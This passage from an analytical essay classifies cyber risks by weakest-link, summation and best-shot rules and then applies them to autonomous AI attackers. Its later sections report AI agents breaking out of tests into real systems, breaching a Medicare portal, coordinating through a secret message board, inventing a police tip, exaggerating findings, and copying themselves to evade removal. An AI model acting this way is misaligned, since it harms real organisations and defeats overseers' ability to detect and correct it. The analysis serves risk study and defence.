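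The blackout also disrupted railways, traffic signals and telecommunications. Other infrastructure may consist of separate local systems, such as the waterworks of neighbouring towns, whose losses would normally add up. But if they all need the same grid and have no backup power, none of them can run when the grid fails.

### Thirty breaches in Poland

On 29 December 2025, attackers broke into at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland and damaged their control equipment. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the national computer emergency team, found that grid operators lost contact with the farms but the farms kept generating. The attackers had enough access to interrupt generation too. Even if all the farms had stopped, the Polish grid would have remained stable under the conditions at the time.

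The farms all used the same brand of remote-access device, which was open to the internet and did not require a second login step. Many control devices still had their factory passwords. Companies in the industry often reuse accounts and passwords across sites, so one stolen password may have given access to many farms.

These shared weaknesses made it easier to breach many farms, but they did not turn the farms into a weakest-link system. Lost output would have added up farm by farm, and the rest of the grid could have replaced it. But if a password let someone switch off more capacity than the grid could replace, a cascade would be possible.

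The same attackers also tried to erase the computers of a plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers, but its security software blocked them. In a follow-up report, CERT Polska (2026) disclosed that the campaign also hit a second heat and power plant, through a private mobile-network connection. Investigators had not seen this method of entry before and took more than three months to work out what had happened. An early count of the breached parts may therefore be too low.

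### Theft from banks and failures of payment

In finance, which rule fits depends on the kind of harm. *Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System* (Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee, 2020) divides cyber incidents into three standard types. A breach of confidentiality exposes data, a failure of availability makes data or systems unusable, and a failure of integrity makes data wrong.

Theft and fraud usually follow summation. In 2016, thieves sent false instructions through SWIFT, the messaging network that banks use for payments, and moved more than $100 million out of the Bangladeshi central bank's account in New York, but other central banks lost no money in the theft.

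Theft can do wider damage if it frightens depositors into withdrawing their money. Eisenbach and colleagues point out that a cyberattack may also give depositors less reason to rush, because a bank whose systems are down can't pay even the people at the front of the queue. But uncertainty about the attack may lead customers to withdraw money from parts of the bank that still work.

When a bank can't make payments, the harm spreads more directly, because other banks count on that money for their own payments. Eisenbach and colleagues simulated this with records from Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's system for large payments. They assumed one of the five most active banks could receive payments for a day but not send any, so money piled up there. They counted another bank as impaired if its end-of-day reserves fell far enough below their usual level.

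On average, 6% of banks became impaired, but they held 38% of all bank assets, excluding the attacked bank. The journal version, *Cyber risk and the US financial system* (Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee, 2022), lowered the second figure to 31%. Both results lie between pure summation, under which the other banks would be unharmed, and the weakest-link rule, under which they would all be impaired.

The damage depends heavily on which banks are attacked and when, so the number of banks attacked predicts it poorly. The impact was about 11% greater on the worst days of the year for the system as a whole. An attacker who knew the worst date for a particular large bank could raise the impact by 38%. On 9% of days, disabling some group of American banks, each with less than $10 billion in assets, could impair at least one of the largest banks. When the simulation also included small branches of foreign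 banks, the figure rose to 72% of days. An attacker would still have to identify the right group and disable every bank in it.

The damage grows more than proportionally as recovery takes longer. The banks' combined shortfall was $122 billion on the first day and about $1 trillion by the fifth, compared with $610 billion if it had grown in proportion to time. An outage of a few hours may do little more than delay payments, but one that lasts a week could threaten banks that weren't attacked.

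These estimates come from the basic simulation, in which other banks carry on as normal and the Federal Reserve doesn't lend them extra money. If banks hold back payments to protect themselves, the impact on the network rises by only about 1%, but the payments that fail to go through can exceed two and a half times the country's daily GDP. Emergency lending could cover a shortage of cash, but it would be less useful if the attack had corrupted the records and nobody could be sure who owed what.

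Shared payment systems come closer to the weakest-link rule. CHIPS and CLS, which settle large payments and currency trades, reduce the cash banks need by offsetting what they owe each other. If one bank owes another $100 million and is owed $90 million in return, only $10 million has to change hands instead of $190 million. If one of these systems failed, banks could switch to Fedwire, which resembles the best-shot rule, but according to Eisenbach and colleagues, they would have to process extra payments worth about three times their daily reserves. Like the last of the three power lines, Fedwire is a useful backup only if it can handle the load.

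### Suppliers that many firms share

Two banks that do no business with each other may still stop operating at the same time because they use the same supplier. Eisenbach and colleagues used regulators' lists of suppliers' clients to simulate an outage at all of one supplier's clients at once. When the supplier had several large and medium-sized clients, the outage impaired banks holding an average of 60% of all bank assets. A smaller failure of this kind occurred in March 2020, when Finastra, which provides payment services to banks, disconnected its servers to contain an attack and some of its customers lost access to payments.

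Baker and Lee (2026), in *Systemic Cyber Risk*, a study from the Federal Reserve Banks of New York and Richmond, built an index of the whole US financial system's vulnerability. The index is

A × (T₁F₁ + T₂F₂ + … + TₙFₙ)

where A measures how active attackers are, T is a firm's expected number of cyber incidents and F is the harm to the system if that firm fails. The index adds up expected losses, but a few firms dominate the sum. In the version based on payments, the five largest payment banks account for most of it. Baker and Lee also rank technology suppliers, using about 12,000 links between 121 suppliers and some 800 financial institutions. Microsoft accounts for more than half of that index.

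Firms in the model behind the index ignore part of the harm to others, as they do in Varian's model. A firm that counts only a tenth of that harm adds ten times as much to the index as it would if it counted all of it.

The sum is better for ranking suppliers than for predicting the damage from an outage. Baker and Lee calculate a supplier's F by adding up the F of each client, weighted by how much the client depends on the supplier. If five banks each threatened 38% of the system and depended fully on one supplier, the supplier would score 190%. The true figure can't exceed 100%, but the sum can because the five banks would impair many of the same victims, which are then counted more than once. Microsoft's large share also covers many products, which wouldn't all fail at once. The simulation of a simultaneous outage, which gave 60%, is a better guide to the damage one failure could do.

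Regulators have trouble finding out how much firms depend on the same suppliers. In a 2025 report on financial firms' use of AI, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that monitors the financial system, named this dependence among the weaknesses hardest to track. Data are scarce, and suppliers and their clients disclose too little. The FSB speech *Strengthening the crisis-preparedness community in an interconnected world* describes a recent example in which a Google Cloud failure in London disrupted card payments, transfers and cash withdrawals at Revolut, a financial app, along with services at several other institutions.

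PYMNTS's *Financial Stability Council Trains Its Lens on Cyberattacks and AI* describes a warning from a council of senior US regulators. The council acknowledged that cyber incidents had not yet caused major financial instability, but was concerned that some critical suppliers are hard to replace. Which rule applies depends on how quickly clients could switch. If a bank can move its payments to another supplier within an hour, the two suppliers form a best-shot system. If the move takes months, each supplier is indispensable to its own clients.

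### Secrets, copies and records

Information systems can follow all three rules at once, even for the same data. If a company keeps a secret encryption key on several computers, a thief needs to break into only one of them, so the key's secrecy follows the weakest-link rule. If the company runs a website on several servers, any one of which can handle all the visitors, the website's availability follows the best-shot rule. Losses from stolen personal records usually follow the summation rule, because each person whose records leak suffers a separate harm.

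Every extra copy of a key protects against loss but increases the risk of theft. One way to address this trade-off is a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. It splits a key into pieces so that, for example, any two of three pieces can rebuild it but one piece alone reveals nothing.

| How the company keeps the key | Chance that the key leaks | Chance that the key is lost |
|---|---|---|
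| One copy | 5% | 5% |
| Three full copies | 14.3% | 0.01% |
| Three pieces, any two of which are enough | 0.7% | 0.7% |

With three pieces, a thief or a saboteur has to succeed at two sites, so the company is safer against both than with one copy. This advantage disappears if one administrator's password opens all three sites.

Copies also give less protection against false data than against lost data. Many databases copy each change to every server within seconds. If an intruder changes a patient's blood type on one server, the others soon have the error too. The database is therefore a weakest-link system for accuracy, although it is a best-shot system for staying in service. A backup that the intruder can't reach restores the best-shot rule, but only if someone notices the error while a backup from before it still exists.

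Losses from stolen personal records don't always add up exactly. A second theft of the same addresses does little further harm, but a thief who combines a name from one company with a bank account number from another may be able to do more than with either alone. An analyst should therefore consider how many people are affected and what the thief can do to them, as well as the number of records.

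### When every copy runs the same software

In June 2017, attackers hid destructive malware, later named NotPetya, in an update to an accounting program that many companies in Ukraine used. The malware then used stolen passwords and known flaws in Windows to spread through company networks, including that of the Danish shipping company Maersk. Maersk's network was a weakest-link system for entry because, as the journalist Andy Greenberg reported in *Wired* in 2018, the malware needed only one Maersk computer with the accounting program to get in.

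Maersk had about 150 servers that managed its staff's logins, and they copied their data to each other so that any of them could replace the rest. But they all ran Windows on a connected network, and the malware wiped nearly all of them at about the same time. Only a server in Ghana survived, because a power cut had taken it offline before the attack. Maersk used its copy of the data to rebuild the system.

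One surviving copy is enough to save data, so the best-shot rule held for Maersk's data, though only by luck. It didn't hold for the service, because keeping a service running takes a surviving copy that can do the work immediately. Maersk's chairman said the company had to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers, which took ten days.

In July 2024, CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, accidentally sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. These were less than 1% of all Windows computers, but many belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks. Spare check-in computers didn't help an airline if they had received the same update. The FSB speech cites the outage as an example of how trouble at one supplier can affect services in many countries.

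CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but this didn't repair the computers that had already crashed. Staff had to fix many of them by hand, one at a time. The update had reached all the computers together, but recovery was a summation task because it depended on the total hours of work available.

A supplier can limit such accidents by sending each update to a few computers first. If CrowdStrike had started with 1% of the computers that crashed and waited for reports, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. Staged updates are less effective against an attacker, who can program malicious code to stay inactive until every computer has it. Waiting also delays the update's intended protection for the remaining computers.

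Running different software on the backups helps in both cases, but it makes a secret harder to keep, because a thief can use a flaw in any of the systems. A company may therefore want different software for the servers behind its public website and a single, carefully maintained system for its keys.

### A classification by asset and type of harm

No single rule fits a whole sector, because the rule depends on the asset and the type of harm. The table gives the best-fitting rule for each case and evidence that would justify changing it.

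| Asset | Type of harm | Best-fitting rule | Evidence that would change the classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local power distribution | Outages | Summation | An outage at one company that switches off equipment at others |
| Wind and solar farms | Lost generation | Summation, up to the amount the grid can replace | One password or controller that can switch off more than that amount |
| Transmission grid | Blackout | Survives any one loss, but weakest-link when safety margins are too small | Tests showing that the grid can split up and keep most customers supplied after several losses |
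| Bank accounts and payment cards | Theft and fraud | Summation | Thefts that cause withdrawals from banks the thieves did not rob |
| A large bank's payments | One-day outage | Summation, with large spillovers | Emergency lending that stops the spillovers, or an outage that lasts for days and spreads to most banks |
| A payment, clearing or cloud provider | Long outage | Weakest-link for the firms that need it | A drill in which clients switch to another provider before serious harm occurs |
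| A secret kept in several places | Disclosure | Weakest-link | Separate pieces that are useless on their own |
| A service with several copies | Outage | Best-shot | A shared update, password or network that can disable every copy |
| A database that copies every change | False data | Weakest-link | Older backups out of an intruder's reach, and checks that find errors in time |
| Personal records | Disclosure | Summation | Thefts that do much more harm in combination, or a single leak that closes the organisation |

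## What autonomous AI attackers change

The best-fitting rule for an asset also depends on what the attacker wants from it. Attacks by autonomous AIs, which plan and carry out intrusions with little human help, therefore need not all follow the weakest-link rule. People often assume they do, reasoning that the defender has to stop every attempt while the AI needs to succeed only once. The IRA made the same argument in 1984, after its bomb in Brighton failed to kill Margaret Thatcher. It said that it only had to be lucky once, while the British government would always have to be lucky.

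Applied to AI, the argument has four premises:

- One breach achieves the attacker's aim.
- Attempts are cheap.
- Failures carry no penalty.
- The defender cannot recover.

If all four are true, even a very unreliable attacker is likely to succeed eventually. An AI whose attempts each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of success has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 independent attempts, and a 99.3% chance in 5,000.

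### The four premises

Whether a single breach is enough depends on the attacker's aim, and often it is not. An intruder in a bank's network still has to move the money before the bank can stop the transfer, and breaking into one power company does not by itself black out a country. But attackers can choose their aims, and a single breach may be enough for some serious ones, such as copying a weapon design.

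In April 2026, there was a good case that attacks by AI were expensive. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had just become the first model to complete a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, but Bowley (2026), in *AI "Watershed Moment" or expensive pen tester?*, calculated that a human expert would do the same job faster, more reliably and for less money. By December, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into a harder simulated network in all 12 of its attempts. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). At $100 an hour, that would pay an expert for half an hour. The average attempt may have cost more, and the testers had switched off the model's safeguards, so a criminal would also have to get hold of a model without working ones.

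A failed attempt can give the attacker away. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failure has a probability q of getting the attacker shut out for good. The chance that the attacker ever gets in is then

p / (p + q − pq)

however cheap the attempts are. If p is 1%, the attacker is certain to get in eventually when q is zero, but has only a 50% chance when q is 1% and a 9% chance when q is 10%. A defender who catches one failure in ten would therefore stop about nine out of ten such attackers.

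Real defenders may catch far fewer. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Claude models that broke into the systems of three real organisations during tests. Neither of the two organisations Anthropic had reached by publication had noticed the intrusion. Criminals who lose one account can also open another. But the penalty for being caught may be heavier for an AI that acts against its developer's wishes, because all copies of a model share the same weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. A developer who catches one copy can therefore restrict or retrain them all.

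Defenders can also recover from many attacks. Power came back within hours after the 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid, and governments plan for longer emergencies. iTnews (2026) reported in July that Australia's cybersecurity agency had told operators of essential services to be ready to isolate their systems for three months. But no recovery plan can undo a death or make a published secret private again, and attackers can target the recovery too, as they did in Ukraine.

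Defenders often need to make only one of the premises false. An attacker that could effortlessly keep trying forever still fails if its early failures get it locked out, and it gains little from disabling a service that is restored within an hour.

### Matching aims to rules

The table sorts four possible aims by the number of successes they require. As before, it names each rule from the defender's side.

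| What the attacker wants | Successes needed | Defender's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Money or computing power | As many as possible | Summation |
| One secret | One | Weakest-link |
| The collapse of a society's essential services | Many at about the same time | Closer to best-shot |
| Survival when defenders try to remove it | One copy that they miss | Weakest-link |

The "only once" argument leaves out losses that add up across victims, such as stolen money. An attack that costs $5,000 and succeeds 10% of the time is profitable only if a success brings in more than $50,000. If the cost falls to $50, that threshold falls to $500. Cheaper attacks therefore expose many small businesses that attackers used to ignore, and total losses could grow a great deal without any single serious breach. Stolen computing power adds up in the same way, since ten hijacked servers do about ten times as much work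 as one.

A spy who wants one secret and a saboteur who wants to shut down essential services benefit from better AI at different times. Suppose there are 20 targets, and each attack succeeds or fails independently. The spy needs only one success because every target holds the secret, while the saboteur needs at least 15 because people can cope with fewer closures.

| Success rate at each target | Spy: at least 1 of 20 | Average number of successes | Saboteur: at least 15 of 20 |
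|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 64% | 1 | Practically zero |
| 30% | 99.9% | 6 | 0.004% |
| 70% | Almost 100% | 14 | 42% |
| 90% | Almost 100% | 18 | 99% |

The spy has a good chance of succeeding even while the AI is unreliable, but the saboteur has almost none until the AI's success rate is well above one half. Beyond that point, the saboteur's chance rises quickly. A long period without a large-scale disaster is therefore weak evidence of safety if attackers are improving.

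Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) assesses the risk that the company's summer 2025 models would take harmful actions of their own accord. It offers stronger reassurance about harms that require long, reliable execution than about harms from one-off actions. If the table is a fair guide, that reassurance weakens as models become more reliable.

An AI that has copied itself onto other computers survives if even one copy escapes removal. This makes survival a best-shot problem for the AI and removal a weakest-link problem for the people trying to remove it. If they have an independent 95% chance of finding each of 20 copies, they have only a 36% chance of finding them all.

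But a surviving copy may not be able to do anything, because a large model needs expensive hardware to run. Like Maersk's server in Ghana, the copy preserves the data without keeping the service running. Defenders who can't find every stored copy can still look for unexplained use of computing power and cut off the money that pays for it. This may slow an AI down rather than stop it. In one of the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July, Claude Mythos 5 needed a phone number to open an email account and tried several ways of getting money for one. They all failed, but it then found a free email provider.

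### Reported cases

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group's members chose the targets and told Claude it was doing defensive testing for a legitimate security firm. Claude then carried out 80–90% of the tactical work. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions, or about one in six targets if a handful means five.

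The human operators mostly approved the next step. In Anthropic's example of a break-in, Claude worked for one to four hours while its operator spent two to ten minutes. At those ratios, one person could supervise between 6 and 120 intrusions at once. However, Claude often exaggerated what it had found and sometimes made things up, including passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results.

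On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health institute. It then broke into a portal for Medicare statistics, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). It retrieved some non-public data, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had read patient records. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reported that the prime minister said nobody believed it had accessed personal information. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) lists three other government systems as potentially compromised.

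OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of agent runs. It emailed the agency that runs Medicare on 10 September, 83 days after the breach.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers various smaller cases, some of them on US government websites. For example, Claude models ran commands on a server through a basic software flaw and got around restrictions on data. In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder while practising tasks on randomly chosen web pages. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model sent the tip on 18 July and Anthropic discovered it on 28 September. A filter marked the tip as spam and nobody investigated it. US authorities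 still criticised the two-month delay, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026).

The break-ins during Anthropic's tests are the best indication of how many attempts may lie behind a success. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model entered real systems, four of them at the same company. The models had instructions to break into a simulated network, and the prompt wrongly stated that they had no internet access. In one run, a model that couldn't reach its simulated target scanned about 9,000 other targets on the internet and broke into one. This resembles the weakest-target game described earlier, in which only the least protected suffer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth incident, from January, which came to light in August.

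| Case | Targets tried | Successes | Known harm | Time to detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage, 2025 | About 30 | A handful | Stolen passwords and internal data | Not reported |
| Medicare portal, June 2026 | 2, and possibly others | 1 confirmed | Some non-public data read | Up to 54 days for OpenAI, 84 for the agency |
| Unintended actions, reported October 2026 | Not reported | Several websites | Minimal, according to Anthropic | 72 days for the police tip |
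| Break-ins during Anthropic's tests, 2026 | About 9,000 in one run | 4 incidents | Stolen passwords and access to several hundred rows of data | About 7 months for the earliest |

In each of these cases, the victims' losses were separate and would add up. None of the attacks brought down a system that many others needed. This supports the summation rule, but the evidence is limited. In the last three cases, the models were trying to finish a task, and nobody had asked them to do damage. Someone who wanted to cause harm could have done more damage with the same access. The table also omits undiscovered attacks.

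Other attacks may take longer to detect than those in the table. AI developers discovered all the cases in the table, mostly by searching records of what their own models had done. A criminal who runs a freely downloadable model on private computers leaves the developer no such records.

Even a developer with full records can be slow to notice an attack by its own agents. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. OpenAI didn't know about it until a week later, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (2026) reports that accounts on four other services were also affected because their login details were publicly exposed.

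### Better attacks or more of them

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. One of them, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and would take human experts about 20 hours. The first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later version did so in 6 of 10, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. If all the steps were equally hard and independent, the chance of failing a given step would have fallen from 3.7% to 1.6%.

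The newest range, Zero Energy, has stronger security, and its designers did not plant a way in. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026) gives the results from December. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated technical problem stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

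Twelve successes out of twelve don't prove that a model always succeeds, since a model with a true success rate of 78% would do as well one time in twenty. A setup error also gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. No security team was watching the network, so in the earlier formula, the test measured p and set q to zero. It is strong evidence that these models can find a way through a well-protected network, but not that they could do so unnoticed.

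An attacker can also pay for a better attempt. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, an AISI study of seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, found that each tenfold increase in the computing power a model used during an attack improved its performance by about the same amount, with no sign of levelling off. Further progress is therefore possible but increasingly expensive. If ten times the computing power lets a model complete four more steps, for example, the next four take a hundred times the original amount.

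AI raises both the success rate and the number of attempts. In the AISI results, newer models completed attacks that older ones could not. In the espionage case, Claude worked on several targets at once and made thousands of requests, often several per second. How much each effect matters depends on the rule. A spy can make up for a low success rate with more attempts, but a saboteur who needs 15 of 20 targets at about the same time benefits more from a high success rate.

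### Whether copies fail together

More attempts help an attacker only if their outcomes can differ. Suppose an attacker runs 100 copies of a model against one network, and each has a 5% chance of success. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one copy gets in is 99.4%. But the 5% might mean that the model always succeeds against one network in twenty and always fails against the rest. In that case all 100 copies succeed or fail together, and the chance that at least one gets in is still 5%.

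The evidence suggests that copies of the same model often, but not always, succeed or fail together. On Zero Energy, every run of GPT-5.6 Sol failed and every completed run of the two newer models succeeded, so ten more attempts with GPT-5.6 Sol would probably have achieved less than one with a newer model. On The Last Ones, copies of the same model had different results.

Copies also differ in whether they misbehave. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines a test in which AISI had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 access to the internet. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. If each run had the same independent chance of doing so, there would be a 90% chance of at least one such case in ten runs. A developer that wants none of its copies to misbehave has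 a weakest-link problem, even if most behave well.

For defenders, shared failures among attackers have the same effects as the shared flaws described earlier. They make a secret safer, because the attacker's many attempts amount to only a few different ones, but they make large-scale sabotage more likely, because the attackers also succeed together. If 20 copies of an AI attack 20 similar networks, each attack might have a 30% chance of success. At least 15 attacks would then succeed 0.004% of the time if the outcomes were independent, whereas all 20 would succeed 30% of the time if the copies always succeeded or failed together.

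Attackers can reduce this dependence by using several models or by giving each copy a different approach. Copies may also work together. Fortune reported that the agents that broke into Hugging Face used a secret message board. If all the copies pursue the same goal, they lack the reason that human hackers have to free ride in Chowdhury and Topolyan's model, which is to save themselves effort at the others' expense. But a message board leaves evidence of every copy that uses it.

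### Finding a flaw and installing the fix

Defenders can use the same models to look for flaws in their own software. Finding any one flaw in a widely used program is a best-shot task, because once somebody has found it, the program's maker can write a fix for every user. But best-shot tasks encourage free riding, so a company that relies on a free program may hope someone else will pay for the search.

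One response is Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gave a limited group of organisations access to Mythos Preview for defensive work instead of releasing it to everyone (Airbus Protect, 2026). The organisations could then look for flaws before most attackers had a model of similar strength.

How much the head start helps depends on whether copies of the model miss the same flaws. Suppose a program has 20 serious flaws and one search has an 80% chance of finding each of them. The maker searches once and fixes what it finds, and then an attacker searches once with the same model. If each search misses flaws independently, the attacker has a 97% chance of finding at least one that remains. If the maker searches five times first, that chance falls to 0.5%. If every copy misses the same flaws, the attacker finds nothing even if the maker has searched only once. In either case, an attacker with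 a better model could still find something.

Installing the fix is different because each operator has to do it on its own computers. Installation follows summation if losses from the unprotected computers are separate, and the weakest-link rule if the network has no internal barriers.

Operators are often slow to install fixes. Verizon's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organisations took about 55 days from a fix's release to repair half of the serious flaws that attackers were known to be using. Attackers had typically begun to use such flaws on a large scale within five days. If organisations installed fixes at a steady rate that reached half in 55 days, about 94% of the flaws would still be open after five. A fix can also help attackers, because they can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed. AI makes that comparison faster, so finding a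 flaw and publishing its fix could leave slow operators worse off for a time.

The Medicare case shows how an operator can lose days before it starts on a fix. OpenAI's email arrived at 2.42 on a Thursday morning, in an inbox for tips from the public. According to Information Age, the agency's staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. They began to check the claim on Monday and confirmed the flaw on Tuesday, five days after the email. By comparison, the fastest run on Zero Energy took less than six hours.

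Installing fixes faster doesn't help with every weakness. More than three months before the NotPetya attack, Microsoft released a fix for the Windows flaws it used, but the malware could still reach computers that had the fix by using stolen passwords.

Automatic updates can let a supplier install a fix on thousands of systems with a single decision. This is quick, but one mistake can then reach every customer, as happened with the CrowdStrike update. AI could reduce this risk by testing each fix on an operator's own equipment first. For hospitals and power companies, which can't easily stop their machines for an update, such testing may be more useful than finding more flaws.

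### Careless developers

Preventing dangerous AI behaviour at the developer may be easier than protecting every possible victim. Developers' safety efforts are a public good, because people everywhere benefit when a dangerous model stays under control. Safety also looks like a weakest-link good, since one careless developer could release or lose control of a model that harms everyone.

The break-ins during Anthropic's tests show how a small gap can defeat a careful organisation's precautions. All four happened in tests built by the same outside partner, and a misunderstanding between the partner and Anthropic had left the test machines connected to the internet. Anthropic lists several measures that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely, including checking internet access before the tests and monitoring them as they ran. These layers should have formed a best-shot system,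 but neither organisation knew there was a connection to look for.

The weakest-link description can still be misleading when several developers each pose a small risk. If a catastrophe at any one developer would harm everyone, the total risk is close to the sum of the separate risks, so reducing any developer's risk helps, even if others are less careful. The table gives made-up annual risks for five independent developers.

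| Situation | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|
| All five have a risk of 2% | 9.6% |
| One of them reduces its risk to 1% | 8.7% |
| Four have a risk of 0.1% and one has a risk of 10% | 10.4% |
| The four careful developers halve their risks | 10.2% |
| The careless developer halves its risk | 5.4% |

In the first two rows, the risks nearly add up, and it makes no difference which developer improves. In the last three rows, the careless developer accounts for almost all of the risk, so further effort by the others reduces it very little. Safety therefore follows the weakest-link rule more closely when the developers are more unequal. The case for summation is stronger still for smaller incidents, such as those reported so far, because both the risks and the losses add up.

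Deliberate misuse is closer to a true weakest-link problem, because a criminal can try several companies' models and use whichever has the weakest safeguards. When Anthropic banned the accounts behind the espionage campaign, the group lost access to Claude but could look for another model. A developer that strengthens its own safeguards may therefore shift some misuse to other models without preventing the harm. The effort still helps if the remaining models are less capable, because the criminal will succeed less often.

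Hirshleifer's theory suggests that developers with similar aims might match each other's level of safety if each can trust the others to do the same. Outside checks could provide some of that trust. After Anthropic's October report, Conrad Stosz of the AI oversight group Transluce called for independent verification of AI systems, as Bot Mutiny noted. The incidents also led the White House to direct AI companies to secure their systems, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026).

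A developer that cares little about safety, or can't afford it, won't catch up just because the others are careful. As on the island with one low dyke, the others may then benefit from paying for part of its protection. One company could develop a good way of containing models during tests and give it to all its competitors. But as with a software fix, every developer would still have to install it.
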